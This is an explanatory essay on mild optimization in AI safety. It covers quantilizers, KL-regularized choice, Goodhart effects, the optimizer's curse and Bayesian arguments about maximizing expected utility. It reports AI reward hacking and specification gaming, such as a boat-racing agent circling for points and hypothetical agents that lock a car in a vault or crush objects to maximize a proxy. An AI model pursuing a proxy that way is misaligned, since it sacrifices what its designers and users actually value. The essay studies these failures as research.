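# Is mild optimization a principled decision rule or a stopgap for uncertainty that has not been modeled?

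## Mild optimization and the question it raises

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is a family of decision rules under which an agent deliberately stops short of the option that scores highest on the measure its designers gave it. The idea comes from AI safety research. Any measure that people write down will probably leave out something they care about, and a powerful system that maximizes the measure may well damage what was left out. Critics reply that an agent needs no special rule if it correctly represents its uncertainty about the measure, because maximizing expected value would then produce all the restraint that makes sense. On this view, mild optimization is a stopgap for uncertainty that nobody has modeled. Its defenders think that at least some of the restraint belongs in any sensible way of choosing.

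### Why capping the goal does not make an agent stop

Suppose someone wants a powerful AI system to paint one car pink and then stop. An obvious approach is to cap the goal. The designers write a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, and set it to 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to the utility, so the system seems to have no reason to continue after the first.

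The cap fails because the system is never certain that it has succeeded. The paint may peel, the camera may be faulty, or a neighbor may repaint the car blue. An agent under uncertainty ranks its plans by *expected utility*, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. With this utility function, which never exceeds 1, the sum is the probability that at least one car is pink. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of success therefore beats one with a 0.999 probability, and the agent has a reason to add more coats, post guards and paint a few thousand spare cars. If for every plan there is another that uses slightly more energy and is slightly more likely to succeed, the agent will use up all the energy it can reach.

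Adding a penalty for side effects does not solve this on its own. The agent would work just as hard to minimize the penalty, and might find a bizarre plan that happens to count as harmless under the designers' measure of side effects. The designers would like to limit how hard the agent optimizes, whatever its objective.

### Proxies, true utility and beliefs

A *proxy* is the score an agent receives in place of what its designers want. The *true utility* of an outcome is its value by the designers' own standards. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, cites a case from the boat-racing game Coastrunners, where a trained agent maximized its score by driving in a small circle and repeatedly hitting the same boost, without ever completing the race. The in-game score was the proxy, and the designers wanted a boat that races. $U(a)$ denotes the proxy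 score of an action $a$, and $V(a)$ denotes its true utility. The agent can see $U$ but can at best have beliefs about $V$.

Those beliefs take the form of probabilities. A *prior* is the probability distribution an agent holds over the possibilities before it sees some piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the distribution it holds after updating on that evidence by Bayes' rule. An agent in the car case might start out 70 percent sure that the owner cares only about the color and 30 percent sure that the owner also minds paint on the driveway. A complaint about the driveway would shift those numbers. The agent can use its beliefs about $V$ to calculate the expected true utility of each action. Under standard decision theory, the agent should take the action with the highest expected true utility.

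The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the principle of maximizing expected utility determines which act an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires, but not the mental process it should use to choose. The agent doesn't have to list every option and multiply out every probability. Taking shortcuts therefore doesn't by itself violate the principle, and some things that look like mild optimization may be such shortcuts.

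### Three soft rules

The simplest soft rule is the *satisficer*. It accepts any policy (a plan for how to act in each situation) whose expected score clears a threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\text{policy})] \ge t$$

A threshold of 0.95 allows mild plans but doesn't require them. A decent paint job passes, but so does everything else above the threshold, including the plan to cover the galaxy in pink cars and the plan to build a second machine that maximizes.

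Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, designed the *quantilizer* to do better. It needs one extra ingredient, a *base distribution* over actions, for example the actions a human would take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the best-scoring fraction $q$, and draws one at random. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's work, presents the resulting agent as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer. Writing $B(a)$ for the probability of an action under the base distribution, the formula that Carey gives comes to this:

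$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} B(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ scores above the cutoff} \\ \text{whatever probability remains} & \text{if } a \text{ sits exactly at the cutoff} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ scores below it} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $q$ makes the probabilities of the surviving actions add up to one. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that of the base distribution.

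*KL-regularized choice* uses a base distribution too, but replaces the cutoff with a price. The agent picks a whole probability distribution $p$ over actions so as to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}[U(a)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, B), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, B) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{B(a)}$$

The KL term (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when $p$ equals the base distribution and grows as $p$ moves away from it. The number $\beta$ sets how cheap it is to move. This problem has exactly one solution:

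$$p^*(a) = \frac{B(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes two lines. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives $U(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{p^*(a)}{B(a)} + \log Z\right]$. Put that into the objective and it turns into $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*)$, which is largest when $p$ and $p^*$ are the same.

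An invented example with four plans for getting a pink car shows how these rules differ. Each plan's score is the probability that the car is pink and stays pink.

| Plan | Base distribution | Proxy score | 0.1-quantilizer | KL rule, β = 10 | KL rule, β = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One coat by hand | 60% | 0.90 | 0% | 44.7% | 0.1% |
| Two coats with a sprayer | 30% | 0.95 | 0% | 36.8% | 4.5% |
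| Professional respray | 9% | 0.99 | 90% | 16.5% | 73.5% |
| Respray, then lock the car in a vault for good | 1% | 0.9999 | 10% | 2.0% | 22.0% |

A maximizer chooses the vault every time, and the owner never drives the car again. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 accepts any of the last three plans and does not rank them. The 0.1-quantilizer chooses the vault one time in ten. This is bad but bounded, because the vault's base probability is 1 percent and the quantilizer can multiply it by at most ten. The KL rule, by contrast, can bring the vault's probability arbitrarily close to 1 as $\beta$ grows. The vault becomes more likely than the respray once $\beta$ times the difference in their scores exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their base probabilities. Here that happens at a $\beta$ of about 222, and at a $\beta$ of 1,000 the vault gets more than 99.9 percent of the probability.

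Both rules have a parameter that controls how strongly they optimize. A quantilizer with $q = 1$ imitates the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base distribution gives some probability. The KL rule has the same extremes. As *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes, it returns the base distribution at $\beta = 0$ and becomes plain maximization over the actions the base distribution covers as $\beta$ grows without limit. Neither formula determines what value its parameter should take.

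KL-regularized choice is the one rule among these in everyday use. Companies that tune language models to human preferences start from an existing model, which serves as the base distribution, and train it to score well while penalizing drift from the original. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers optimize a cheap proxy, often another language model acting as judge, because the true reward, such as a physician's review of a drafted clinical note, costs too much to collect at scale. The paper assumes that the trained model matches the formula above exactly, and says that this is a simplification. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists reached it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), the literature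 on tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

### How proxies fail

This restraint would be pointless if a higher proxy score always meant a better outcome. A *Goodhart effect* is the loss of true utility that comes from selecting hard on a proxy. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The essay *Goodhart's Curse* (Eliezer Yudkowsky's term) explains that anyone who optimizes $U$ as a stand-in for $V$ is also searching for places where $U$ is higher than $V$. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds.

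The *regressional* effect occurs when the proxy equals true utility plus noise, so picking the highest score selects partly for noise. A coach who drafts a basketball team on height alone will get players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggested. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it is also the mildest. When noise and true ability each follow a bell curve that is the same for every candidate, the candidate with the highest score is still the best bet. The coach should expect less of him than his score suggests, but has no reason to optimize less.

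The *extremal* effect occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a rule that predicts storm damage from its readings would underestimate the damage from the most destructive storms.

In the *causal* effect, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, people carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.

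The *adversarial* effect requires other agents, with their own goals, who respond to the measure. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to kill for the money.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, lists these effects in the rough order they appear as optimization gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A designer who tests a proxy under weak optimization before relying on it, and sees only the regressional effect, has therefore learned little about the extremal one, which may not appear until the agent is already far outside the familiar range. The case for mild optimization rests mostly on failures that appear late and abruptly like this.

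### Caution and softness

An agent might pass over the option with the highest proxy score for two different reasons, and much of the dispute about mild optimization comes from failing to distinguish them.

One reason, *caution*, is that the agent believes some lower-scoring option is better. *Embedded Agency* gives an example. True values follow a bell curve with mean zero (say) and variance 1, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3, and the proxy is always off by exactly 10, upward or downward with even odds. An option that scores 9 has a true value of either −1 or 19, and 19 is far too high, so it must be −1. An option that scores −8 has a true value of either 2 or −18, and −18 is far too low, so it must be 2. An agent that understands the noise therefore picks the option that scored −8 over the one that scored 9, without randomizing.

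That example is contrived, but caution also follows from more natural assumptions. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from a team at AI Safety Camp, works through a case where true values follow a bell curve around zero and the size of the measurement error varies from one action to the next. The agent does not know which actions have the large errors. A very high score is then more likely to come from a very unreliable measurement than from a very good action, so expected true utility peaks at a modest score and falls back toward the average as the score rises further. An agent that maximizes $\mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid U]$, the expected true utility given the scores it has seen, therefore picks an action with a modest score. An onlooker might well call this agent a mild optimizer because it passes up actions with higher proxy scores.

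*Softness* limits how hard an agent pursues the score, regardless of what it believes about particular options. The 0.1-quantilizer in the table does not model the possibility that the owner would hate the vault, and it goes there one time in ten. The owner is protected only because the agent spreads its choice over everything in the top tenth.

We can tell a cautious agent from a soft one by replacing the raw proxy with the agent's best estimate of true utility, corrected for all the noise, bias and trickery it can think of. The cautious agent then has no reason to hold back and takes the top option, while the soft agent still holds back from maximizing its own best estimate.

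The argument that the pink-car system should worry about what its owner would think of the vault is therefore an argument for caution. Critics of mild optimization readily accept it, because they expect a good model of uncertainty to produce that caution. Defending mild optimization is harder, because it requires showing that an agent should sometimes reject the option it expects to be best, all things considered, or at least that it should not trust its own assessment enough to always act on it.

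### What "principled" could mean

People may agree that soft rules can be useful and still disagree about whether they are principled, because "principled" covers several demands. We can separate these demands into three tests.

A soft rule passes the *derivation test* if it is the right way to act given everything the agent believes about the true utility function and everything it cares about, including its attitude to risk if it has one. These must be the agent's actual beliefs and values, because for almost any reasonable penalty on an agent's behavior, a mathematician can construct a worst-case problem for which that penalty is optimal. Proving that a rule is optimal for some problem is therefore easy and isn't enough to pass the test.

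*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives KL-regularized choice as a posterior, with the base distribution as the prior and the score as evidence. The derivation appears to meet the test only because it treats a stipulation as evidence. It stipulates that the output is optimal, with optimality tied to the proxy score, so the agent has not learned anything about what its designers want. The derivation is sound and gives a useful way to think about training, but it leaves open whether an agent with honest beliefs about $V$ would choose this way.

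The *growth test* is whether the rule survives more knowledge and more computing power. There is no dispute that an agent that had $V$ itself should maximize it, since, as *Embedded Agency* points out, none of the Goodhart problems would arise for a system that directly optimized what people want. The test therefore matters for agents that know a great deal but not everything. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski counts it in the quantilizer's favor that greater certainty about the utility function lets the agent safely apply more optimization. A rule does not fail the growth test merely because it allows more optimization as knowledge grows. It fails if better modeling or faster hardware would remove the need for softness altogether while the agent was still uncertain about $V$, leaving only caution.

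A rule passes the *endorsement test* if the agent would approve of it on reflection. An agent has *reflective stability* if it prefers its present way of deciding to any other it could adopt. This might be a matter of integrity for a person, but it also matters in practice for a system that can rewrite its own code or build successors, because a rule the system would rather not follow may not last long.

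A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. A shortcut for a slow computer may be right for an agent that knows its computer is slow, then become useless when the hardware improves. That rule passes the derivation test and fails the growth test. An agent could also keep a rule only because its designers built it to value that rule for its own sake. The rule would pass the endorsement test, but this would give no one else a reason to choose that way.

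A *stopgap* is a rule that fails at least one of the tests, but it may still be well worth using. Engineers build bridges to carry several times the load they expect because they don't know the steel and the traffic perfectly. If they did, most of that margin would be wasted. The AI Safety Camp team reached a similar view. They held that an agent with ideal beliefs about the true utility function should maximize expected utility, but they still studied soft optimizers because they did not think a real agent would have such beliefs.

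## The argument that a well-informed Bayesian would simply maximize

The AI Safety Camp team's view that an agent with ideal beliefs should maximize expected utility follows from a short argument with three premises:

1. The agent can describe its uncertainty about the true utility function $V$ with a probability distribution.
2. The proxy scores $U$ are evidence about $V$, and the agent should update on them as it would on any other evidence.
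3. The best action is the one with the highest expected true utility after that update.

Once the agent has found this action, applying a soft rule cannot improve the expected outcome, because the rule either picks the same action or gives some probability to actions that the agent itself expects to be worse.

In the pink car example, a little uncertainty about what the owner values may be enough to make a maximizer reject the extreme plan. Locking the car in a vault raised the probability of a lasting pink finish from 0.99, with a professional respray alone, to 0.9999. If the agent assigns more than about a 1 percent chance to a vaulted car being worthless to the car's owner, the respray alone has the higher expected true utility, and a plain maximizer chooses it.

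### Treating the score as evidence

Designers usually give an agent a proxy as its goal, but the Bayesian argument requires the agent to treat the proxy as information about a goal that nobody has fully written down. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a grid to reach a flag and loses reward for each turn it takes to get there. With only this reward, the robot runs over a baby on the way. If the designers add a penalty for running over babies, it spares the baby and smashes some vases that they also valued but had not mentioned.

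Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, suggests that the robot should treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed. From a few labeled examples, it might learn that people value about one type of object in six, each a tenth as much as a baby. It can also learn from its designers' corrections. If they raise their guess from one type in twelve to one in nine, then to one in six, and keep finding it too low, the robot can jump ahead to an estimate of one in three. With that estimate, it risks crushing only one unfamiliar object on its way to the flag. If people valued even more of the objects, it would take the longest and safest route. The robot maximizes expected reward throughout, and its restraint comes entirely from its beliefs about the objects.

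### Why the highest score disappoints

An agent that takes the scores at face value has a problem even when the scores contain no systematic error. Call a proxy *unbiased* if its errors average out to zero for every action, whatever the true values are:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid V] = V(a)$$

An action's score is right on average if the action was fixed in advance, but too high on average if the agent chose the action because it had the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the resulting disappointment can be substantial. Suppose every option has a true value of zero and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score then overstates the chosen option's true value by 0.85 on average with three options, and by 1.54 with ten.

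The general proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest score and $a'$ the action with the highest true value. Then

$$U(a^*) - V(a^*) \;\ge\; U(a^*) - V(a') \;\ge\; U(a') - V(a')$$

The left inequality holds because no action has a higher true value than $a'$, and the right one because no action has a higher score than $a^*$. The last expression averages to zero over the errors, because the proxy is unbiased and the errors do not affect which action is truly best. The average of $U(a^*) - V(a^*)$, the amount by which the winning score overstates the true value, therefore cannot be negative. It is positive whenever errors sometimes change which action scores highest.

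This effect is closely related to what economists call the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives some examples. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

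But a disappointed agent hasn't necessarily chosen badly. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is in the over-optimistic estimate. If an agent's scores are all equally noisy, it should lower its expectations but make the same choice.

### Why the highest posterior mean does not

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to rank the options by their posterior means, a procedure they call "disciplined skepticism". The posterior mean of an action is its expected true value given all the scores the agent has seen:

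$$m(a) = \mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid U]$$

Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest posterior mean. The agent works out $\hat a$ from the scores alone, so once the scores are known, $\hat a$ is known too. Its expected true value given those scores is $m(\hat a)$, simply by the definition of $m$. Averaging over all the sets of scores the agent might have seen gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\hat a)] = \mathbb{E}[m(\hat a)]$$

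The agent gets, on average, what it expected. The same reasoning shows that no other rule using the same scores could do better on average. If the rule picks an action $b$, its expected true value is $m(b)$, and $m(b) \le m(\hat a)$ because $\hat a$ has the highest posterior mean. If the rule randomizes, it gets a weighted average of such values, which also cannot exceed $m(\hat a)$.

A posterior mean remains unbiased after selection, but an unbiased proxy doesn't. The proxy is right on average across all the scores that a given true value might produce. An agent that has to choose knows the scores but not the true values, so it needs the posterior mean, which is right on average across all the true values that might lie behind a given set of scores.

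A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Luke Muehlhauser's summary of Smith and Winkler's work, objected that the correction only produces new estimates, which should be open to the same curse. The corrected estimates avoid it because the derivation above holds for any way of picking an action from the scores, including picking the one with the largest corrected estimate. Scores that were merely less noisy would still be open to the curse. The statistician Philip Dawid made the point more generally in 1994, arguing that a posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it stays the same whether the analyst chose the quantity beforehand or picked it because it looked impressive (described in Rasines and Young, *Bayesian Selective Inference*, 2020).

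*Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts an example from the statistician Stephen Senn, in which a company tests a class of drugs and picks the one with the best result. If the true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the measurement error has a variance of 4, the best estimate of the winner's effect is one fifth of its measured effect. That fraction is the same whether the drug beat two competitors or two thousand. The prior already accounts for most drugs doing little, so the analyst doesn't need to discount the estimate further for having picked the winner.

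The correction can also work well in practice. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scored best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the winning version's true lead over its batch average was only 1 to 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang used the loop's own data to estimate how far to shrink the measured leads. In one set of runs, the shrunken leads were off by 0.6 points on average, compared with 5.0 points for the raw leads.

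Over whole runs, however, the Bayesian rule for accepting or rejecting a new version did no better than keeping whichever version scored higher. The rule is optimal for a single decision on fresh questions when the prior and the noise are known. A real loop makes many decisions and reuses its questions, so earlier lucky scores affect later comparisons. An agent would have to model that whole process for the optimality proof to apply.

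### A familiar action and an extreme one

Shrinking every score by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged, so on the Bayesian argument an agent should pass over the top-scoring option only when it has reason to trust some scores less than others.

Suppose that true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each action's measurement error also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The shrinkage formula that Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, use then gives

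$$\mathbb{E}[V(a) \mid U(a) = u] = \frac{u}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

The agent can choose between a familiar action, whose score is fairly reliable, and an extreme one, whose score is mostly guesswork.

| Action | Proxy score | Error variance | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 2 | 0.25 | 2 / 1.25 = 1.6 |
| Extreme | 5 | 9 | 5 / 10 = 0.5 |

A proxy maximizer takes the extreme action, expecting 5 and getting 0.5 on average. The Bayesian always takes the familiar action, even though the extreme one has about a 15 percent chance of being better, and would switch only if the extreme action's proxy score were above 16. This choice is cautious, but it still maximizes expected value. An agent that hedged by taking the extreme action one time in ten would average 1.49, which is 0.11 less than the Bayesian, and would gain nothing in return.

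The same thing happens when people set a pass mark for applicants. *Decision System Engineering* notes that a fixed pass mark on raw scores admits too many people from the group with noisier scores, while a Bayesian evaluator favors the group with less noisy scores.

In this example the agent knew how reliable each score was. Often it won't, and then a high score is itself a warning. Suppose nine actions in ten have an error variance of 0.25, one in ten has an error variance of 9, and the agent can't tell which are which. Bayes' rule gives the following:

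| Proxy score | Probability that the score is the unreliable kind | Expected true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 14% | 1.41 |
| 2.5 | 26% | 1.55 |
| 3 | 48% | 1.40 |
| 4 | 91% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.51 |

A score of 5 almost certainly comes from a large error, so the Bayesian prefers an action that scores 2.5 to one that scores 5, even though only their scores distinguish them.

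The simulations for the *AISC team report* put no upper limit on the size of the error and drew a separate standard deviation for each action from an exponential distribution. The peak at a modest score appeared whether true values followed a bell curve or were spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. At very high scores the agent learns almost nothing about the action, because it can infer only that the measurement failed.

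Statisticians have studied this behavior since at least 1973. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) reports that Dawid showed that year how a posterior automatically ignores an outlier that comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which extreme values are not very rare. With bell curves of known width, by contrast, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observation, so a more extreme observation always pulls it further.

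How cautious the Bayesian should be therefore depends on the shape of the error distribution. The AI Safety Camp team compared many combinations of tails and found that expected true value usually kept rising with the score. It stopped rising only when the errors had heavier tails than the true values and extreme errors were at least as common as in the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially. Otherwise the agent should push the proxy as high as it can, and a soft rule would waste value. The team also found a case, "Goodhart's rollercoaster", in which errors cluster around three different values and expected true value rises and falls several times as the score increases. A rule that avoids only the very highest scores would do badly there, because some middling scores also predict low true value.

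### When ignoring a possible goal is optimal

Armstrong also defends the Bayesian in a case where, unlike in the earlier ones, it looks reckless. A robot can move one square left or right each turn. Under one possible goal, it earns 1 for each turn it spends on the left square, and under the other, 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 percent to the left goal and 49.9 percent to the right, and it cannot learn more about which is correct. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there forever.

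Over 1,000 turns on the left square, the robot expects to earn 501. If it spent half the time on each side, it would expect slightly less than 500, because it would earn nothing while crossing the square between them. This tiny difference leads the robot to ignore a goal that is almost as likely to be right. Many people would feel that it should at least split its time.

Armstrong replies that even someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted this policy in advance, and would object only after learning that the robot favored the other goal. Suppose they knew the robot would end up slightly favoring one goal, but thought each equally likely to be the favorite. They would do better on average with a robot that pursues its favorite all the way, which gives them an even chance of getting everything, than with one that shuttles back and forth and wastes turns in the middle.

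Armstrong argues that the policy still seems wrong because people who fear Goodhart effects know something about the goals that the model leaves out. They may know, for instance, that returns diminish, so that a world with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. If each additional turn on a square is worth a little less than the one before, and the robot discounts the future, it keeps returning to both squares however lopsided its beliefs are. Or they may know that a compromise exists, such as a square that earns 0.7 under the left goal and 0.5 under the right goal. Its expected reward is 0.60 a turn, compared with 0.501 for staying on the left, so the robot goes there. In both cases the robot becomes more balanced because its designers corrected the model, and it still maximizes as hard as before.

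Other missing knowledge is about the probabilities themselves. People suspect that what they want is complicated, but learning systems tend to favor simple explanations, so they may assign the true goal too low a prior probability. People also suspect that some wrong goals are much easier to satisfy than the right one. If so, an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of the candidate goals will put its effort into the easy ones. Armstrong proposes putting all the candidate goals on a common scale to deal with this.

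Armstrong's diagnosis is useful because it turns a vague fear of maximizing into the specific question of what we know that the agent doesn't. But we may not be able to answer that question, or to express the answer as a probability. Armstrong thinks the hardest condition to meet is that the true goal be among the candidates and not be unfairly penalized. If the true goal is missing, he expects Goodhart effects, perhaps disastrous ones, once the agent moves into unfamiliar situations.

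### What the argument proves

Suppose an agent has a single probability distribution over true utilities and proxy scores, and updates it correctly on everything it has seen. Suppose also that the value of an outcome depends on the action taken and not on how the agent chose it, and that working out the best action takes no time or resources. Then, *according to that distribution*, no rule for choosing among the same actions on the same evidence has a higher expected true utility than taking the action with the highest posterior mean. A rule that sometimes takes an action with a lower posterior mean does strictly worse, so softness fails the derivation test for such an agent.

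The proof does not support maximizing the raw proxy. It also does not guarantee a good result in any particular case, since the familiar action in the example above could still turn out badly.

The words "according to that distribution" matter most. In a passage quoted in the AI Safety Camp report, Abram Demski distinguishes two ways to support the argument. One is that the true utility function is, in some objective sense, drawn from the agent's distribution, in which case the guarantee is about what will happen. The other is that the distribution precisely captures the agent's own uncertainty. The guarantee is then about what the agent expects to happen, so it holds even for a badly mistaken agent. Suppose the agent in the two-action example wrongly believed that the extreme action's error variance was 0.25. It would calculate a posterior mean of 4 and take the extreme action, expecting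 no disappointment, but would get 0.5 on average.

Even with a correct prior, the guarantee holds only on average over the cases the prior covers. Rasines and Young give an example in which true values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the error variance is 0.2, and an analyst looks only at cases with a positive score. A case whose true value is −0.5 gets a positive score 13 percent of the time. When it does, a direct calculation shows that the analyst's 90 percent interval contains the true value only about 56 percent of the time. Coverage above 90 percent in other cases makes up for this only if those cases are as common as the prior implies. Rasines and Young conclude that the prior matters more when someone selects on the data. A very flat prior, which statisticians often use to express ignorance, is dangerous here because it barely shrinks the winning score.

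The critic of mild optimization therefore relies heavily on the prior. Ben-Haim, after describing Smith and Winkler's remedy, asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay on choosing between funding opportunities, rejects the premise that precise probabilities can represent all uncertainty and describes the Bayesian corrections as often unrealistic. Demski once held that Bayesian updating beats at least the regressional effect, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, partly because an agent's approximate beliefs about $V$ can themselves act as a proxy.

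## When the agent's beliefs about the proxy are themselves wrong

The proof that a Bayesian should simply maximize takes the agent's probabilities as given. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks what happens when those probabilities are only roughly right, which is the best the agent's designers can hope for.

### A mixture of flawed goals

Suppose the agent has several candidates for the true utility function, $V_1$ to $V_n$, and gives them weights $w_1$ to $w_n$ that add up to one. It then maximizes

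$$M(a) = \sum_i w_i V_i(a)$$

Once the agent has learned all it is going to learn, the weights stop changing and $M$ is a fixed function of actions. The agent then behaves exactly as if its designers had written down $M$ as its goal. Demski argues that if none of the candidates is quite right, their average won't be quite right either, and that Goodhart effects come from maximizing functions that are almost right. The average may be closer to the truth than any single candidate, and so withstand more optimization before it fails, but he sees no reason why it shouldn't eventually fail about as badly.

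Even a small error in a proxy can make maximizing it go badly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any amount of misspecification, some proxy is catastrophic to maximize, though the proof uses a rather unnatural proxy and doesn't show how often training would produce one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a more realistic example, in which an agent can stay at a useful intermediate step or go on to the real goal, which gives a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy rewards the intermediate step even a twentieth as much as the goal, an agent that maximizes its average reward never leaves that step.

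Still, a posterior mean is also a weighted average, and no rule does better when the probabilities are right. Demski calls his argument a loose intuition. To turn it into an objection, he has to explain why the probabilities would be wrong.

### Realizability and calibration

Guarantees for Bayesian learning usually assume *realizability*, meaning that one of the hypotheses the agent considers is true. Demski thinks this is unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model, so the world is more complicated than any distribution the agent can write down. (The hypotheses it leaves out may include some that nobody has thought of.)

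Without realizability, more evidence may not help. For example, an agent might consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads two thirds of the time or that it lands heads one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds for the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. As the tosses go on, the agent will become nearly certain of one hypothesis, then of the other, and so on forever.

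*Calibration* is a different property, which an agent's estimates have if nobody could improve them by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. In Demski's example, an agent's estimates above 0.99 are nearly always too high, and the true values average 0.5. A calibrated learner would notice the pattern and lower its estimates for those options, after which its top choices might have estimates of around 0.989. Bayesian updating doesn't ensure calibration, because an agent can repeatedly observe errors in the same direction and still not correct them if no hypothesis in its prior accounts for them.

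In the earlier example of scores with unknown reliability, one action in ten was unreliable. Suppose the agent is instead certain that only one in a thousand is. It values a score of 4 at almost 3, so it prefers that action to one that scores 2.5. In fact, a score of 4 is worth 0.64 on average, and a score of 2.5 is worth 1.55. Bayes' rule can't correct the mistake, because the agent gave the true proportion a probability of zero. The mistake is still visible in the scores. Among 10,000 actions, the agent should expect about one score above 5 or below −5, but it will find about 114.

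A routine check of predictions against results would catch that error, but a learner becomes calibrated only after seeing enough cases. Demski accepts that calibration largely deals with the regressional effect, but extreme options that the agent has rarely or never tried remain a problem.

### How the agent can sacrifice the true goal

Designers who don't trust their own probabilities might settle for a broad prior, one that gives a reasonable weight to every goal they consider plausible. Demski's reply is that a reasonable weight may not protect the true goal at all. Suppose doing nothing is worth zero under each of three candidates, and the agent is considering this plan:

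| Candidate goal | Weight | Value of the plan | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (the true one) | 0.4 | −10 | −4.0 |
| B | 0.3 | +8 | +2.4 |
| C | 0.3 | +8 | +2.4 |
| Total | 1.0 | | +0.8 |

The agent goes ahead with the plan, although A is the most probable candidate and the plan is a disaster if A is true. A's weight of 0.4 only sets the rate at which the agent trades losses under A for gains under the other candidates, and doesn't reserve 40 percent of the world for A. With these payoffs, the agent would reject the plan only if A's weight were above 0.44.

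The general threshold is one half. Put every candidate on a scale from 0 (the worst available outcome) to 1 (the best), and let $w$ be the weight of the true one. The plan that is best for the true goal is worth at least $w$ to the agent. A plan that gives the true goal a value of $v$ is worth at most $wv + (1 - w)$, so the agent can choose it only if

$$v \ge 2 - \frac{1}{w}$$

A weight of 0.9 guarantees the true goal at least 0.89, a weight of 0.6 guarantees it at least a third, and a weight of 0.5 or less gives no guarantee.

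An agent that is uncertain about its goal will not always compromise between the candidates. In a comment under his post, Demski imagines an agent that gives even odds to wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It could make objects that work as both, but if such an object has to be bigger than a paperclip or a staple, the agent will make whichever single item is most efficient and ignore the other goal. Armstrong makes a related point in *When Goodharting is optimal*. Small errors in the weights on the goals do little harm if some middle course is fairly good under every goal, but they can push the agent all the way to one extreme if every middle course is just a blend of the extremes.

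Demski also argues that the candidates will mostly agree about familiar plans, because the agent fitted them all to the same human feedback, but will diverge on unfamiliar plans, of which there are far more. A powerful search will therefore tend to find strange plans that score very well under most candidates and very badly under one. A commenter objected that the agent would ask its overseers before carrying out any plan that scored very badly under a plausible candidate, since the answer would be so valuable. Demski agreed that a moderately capable agent might. But asking uses resources, and eventually no available evidence may be able to separate the remaining candidates, in which case the agent maximizes whatever mixture of them is left.

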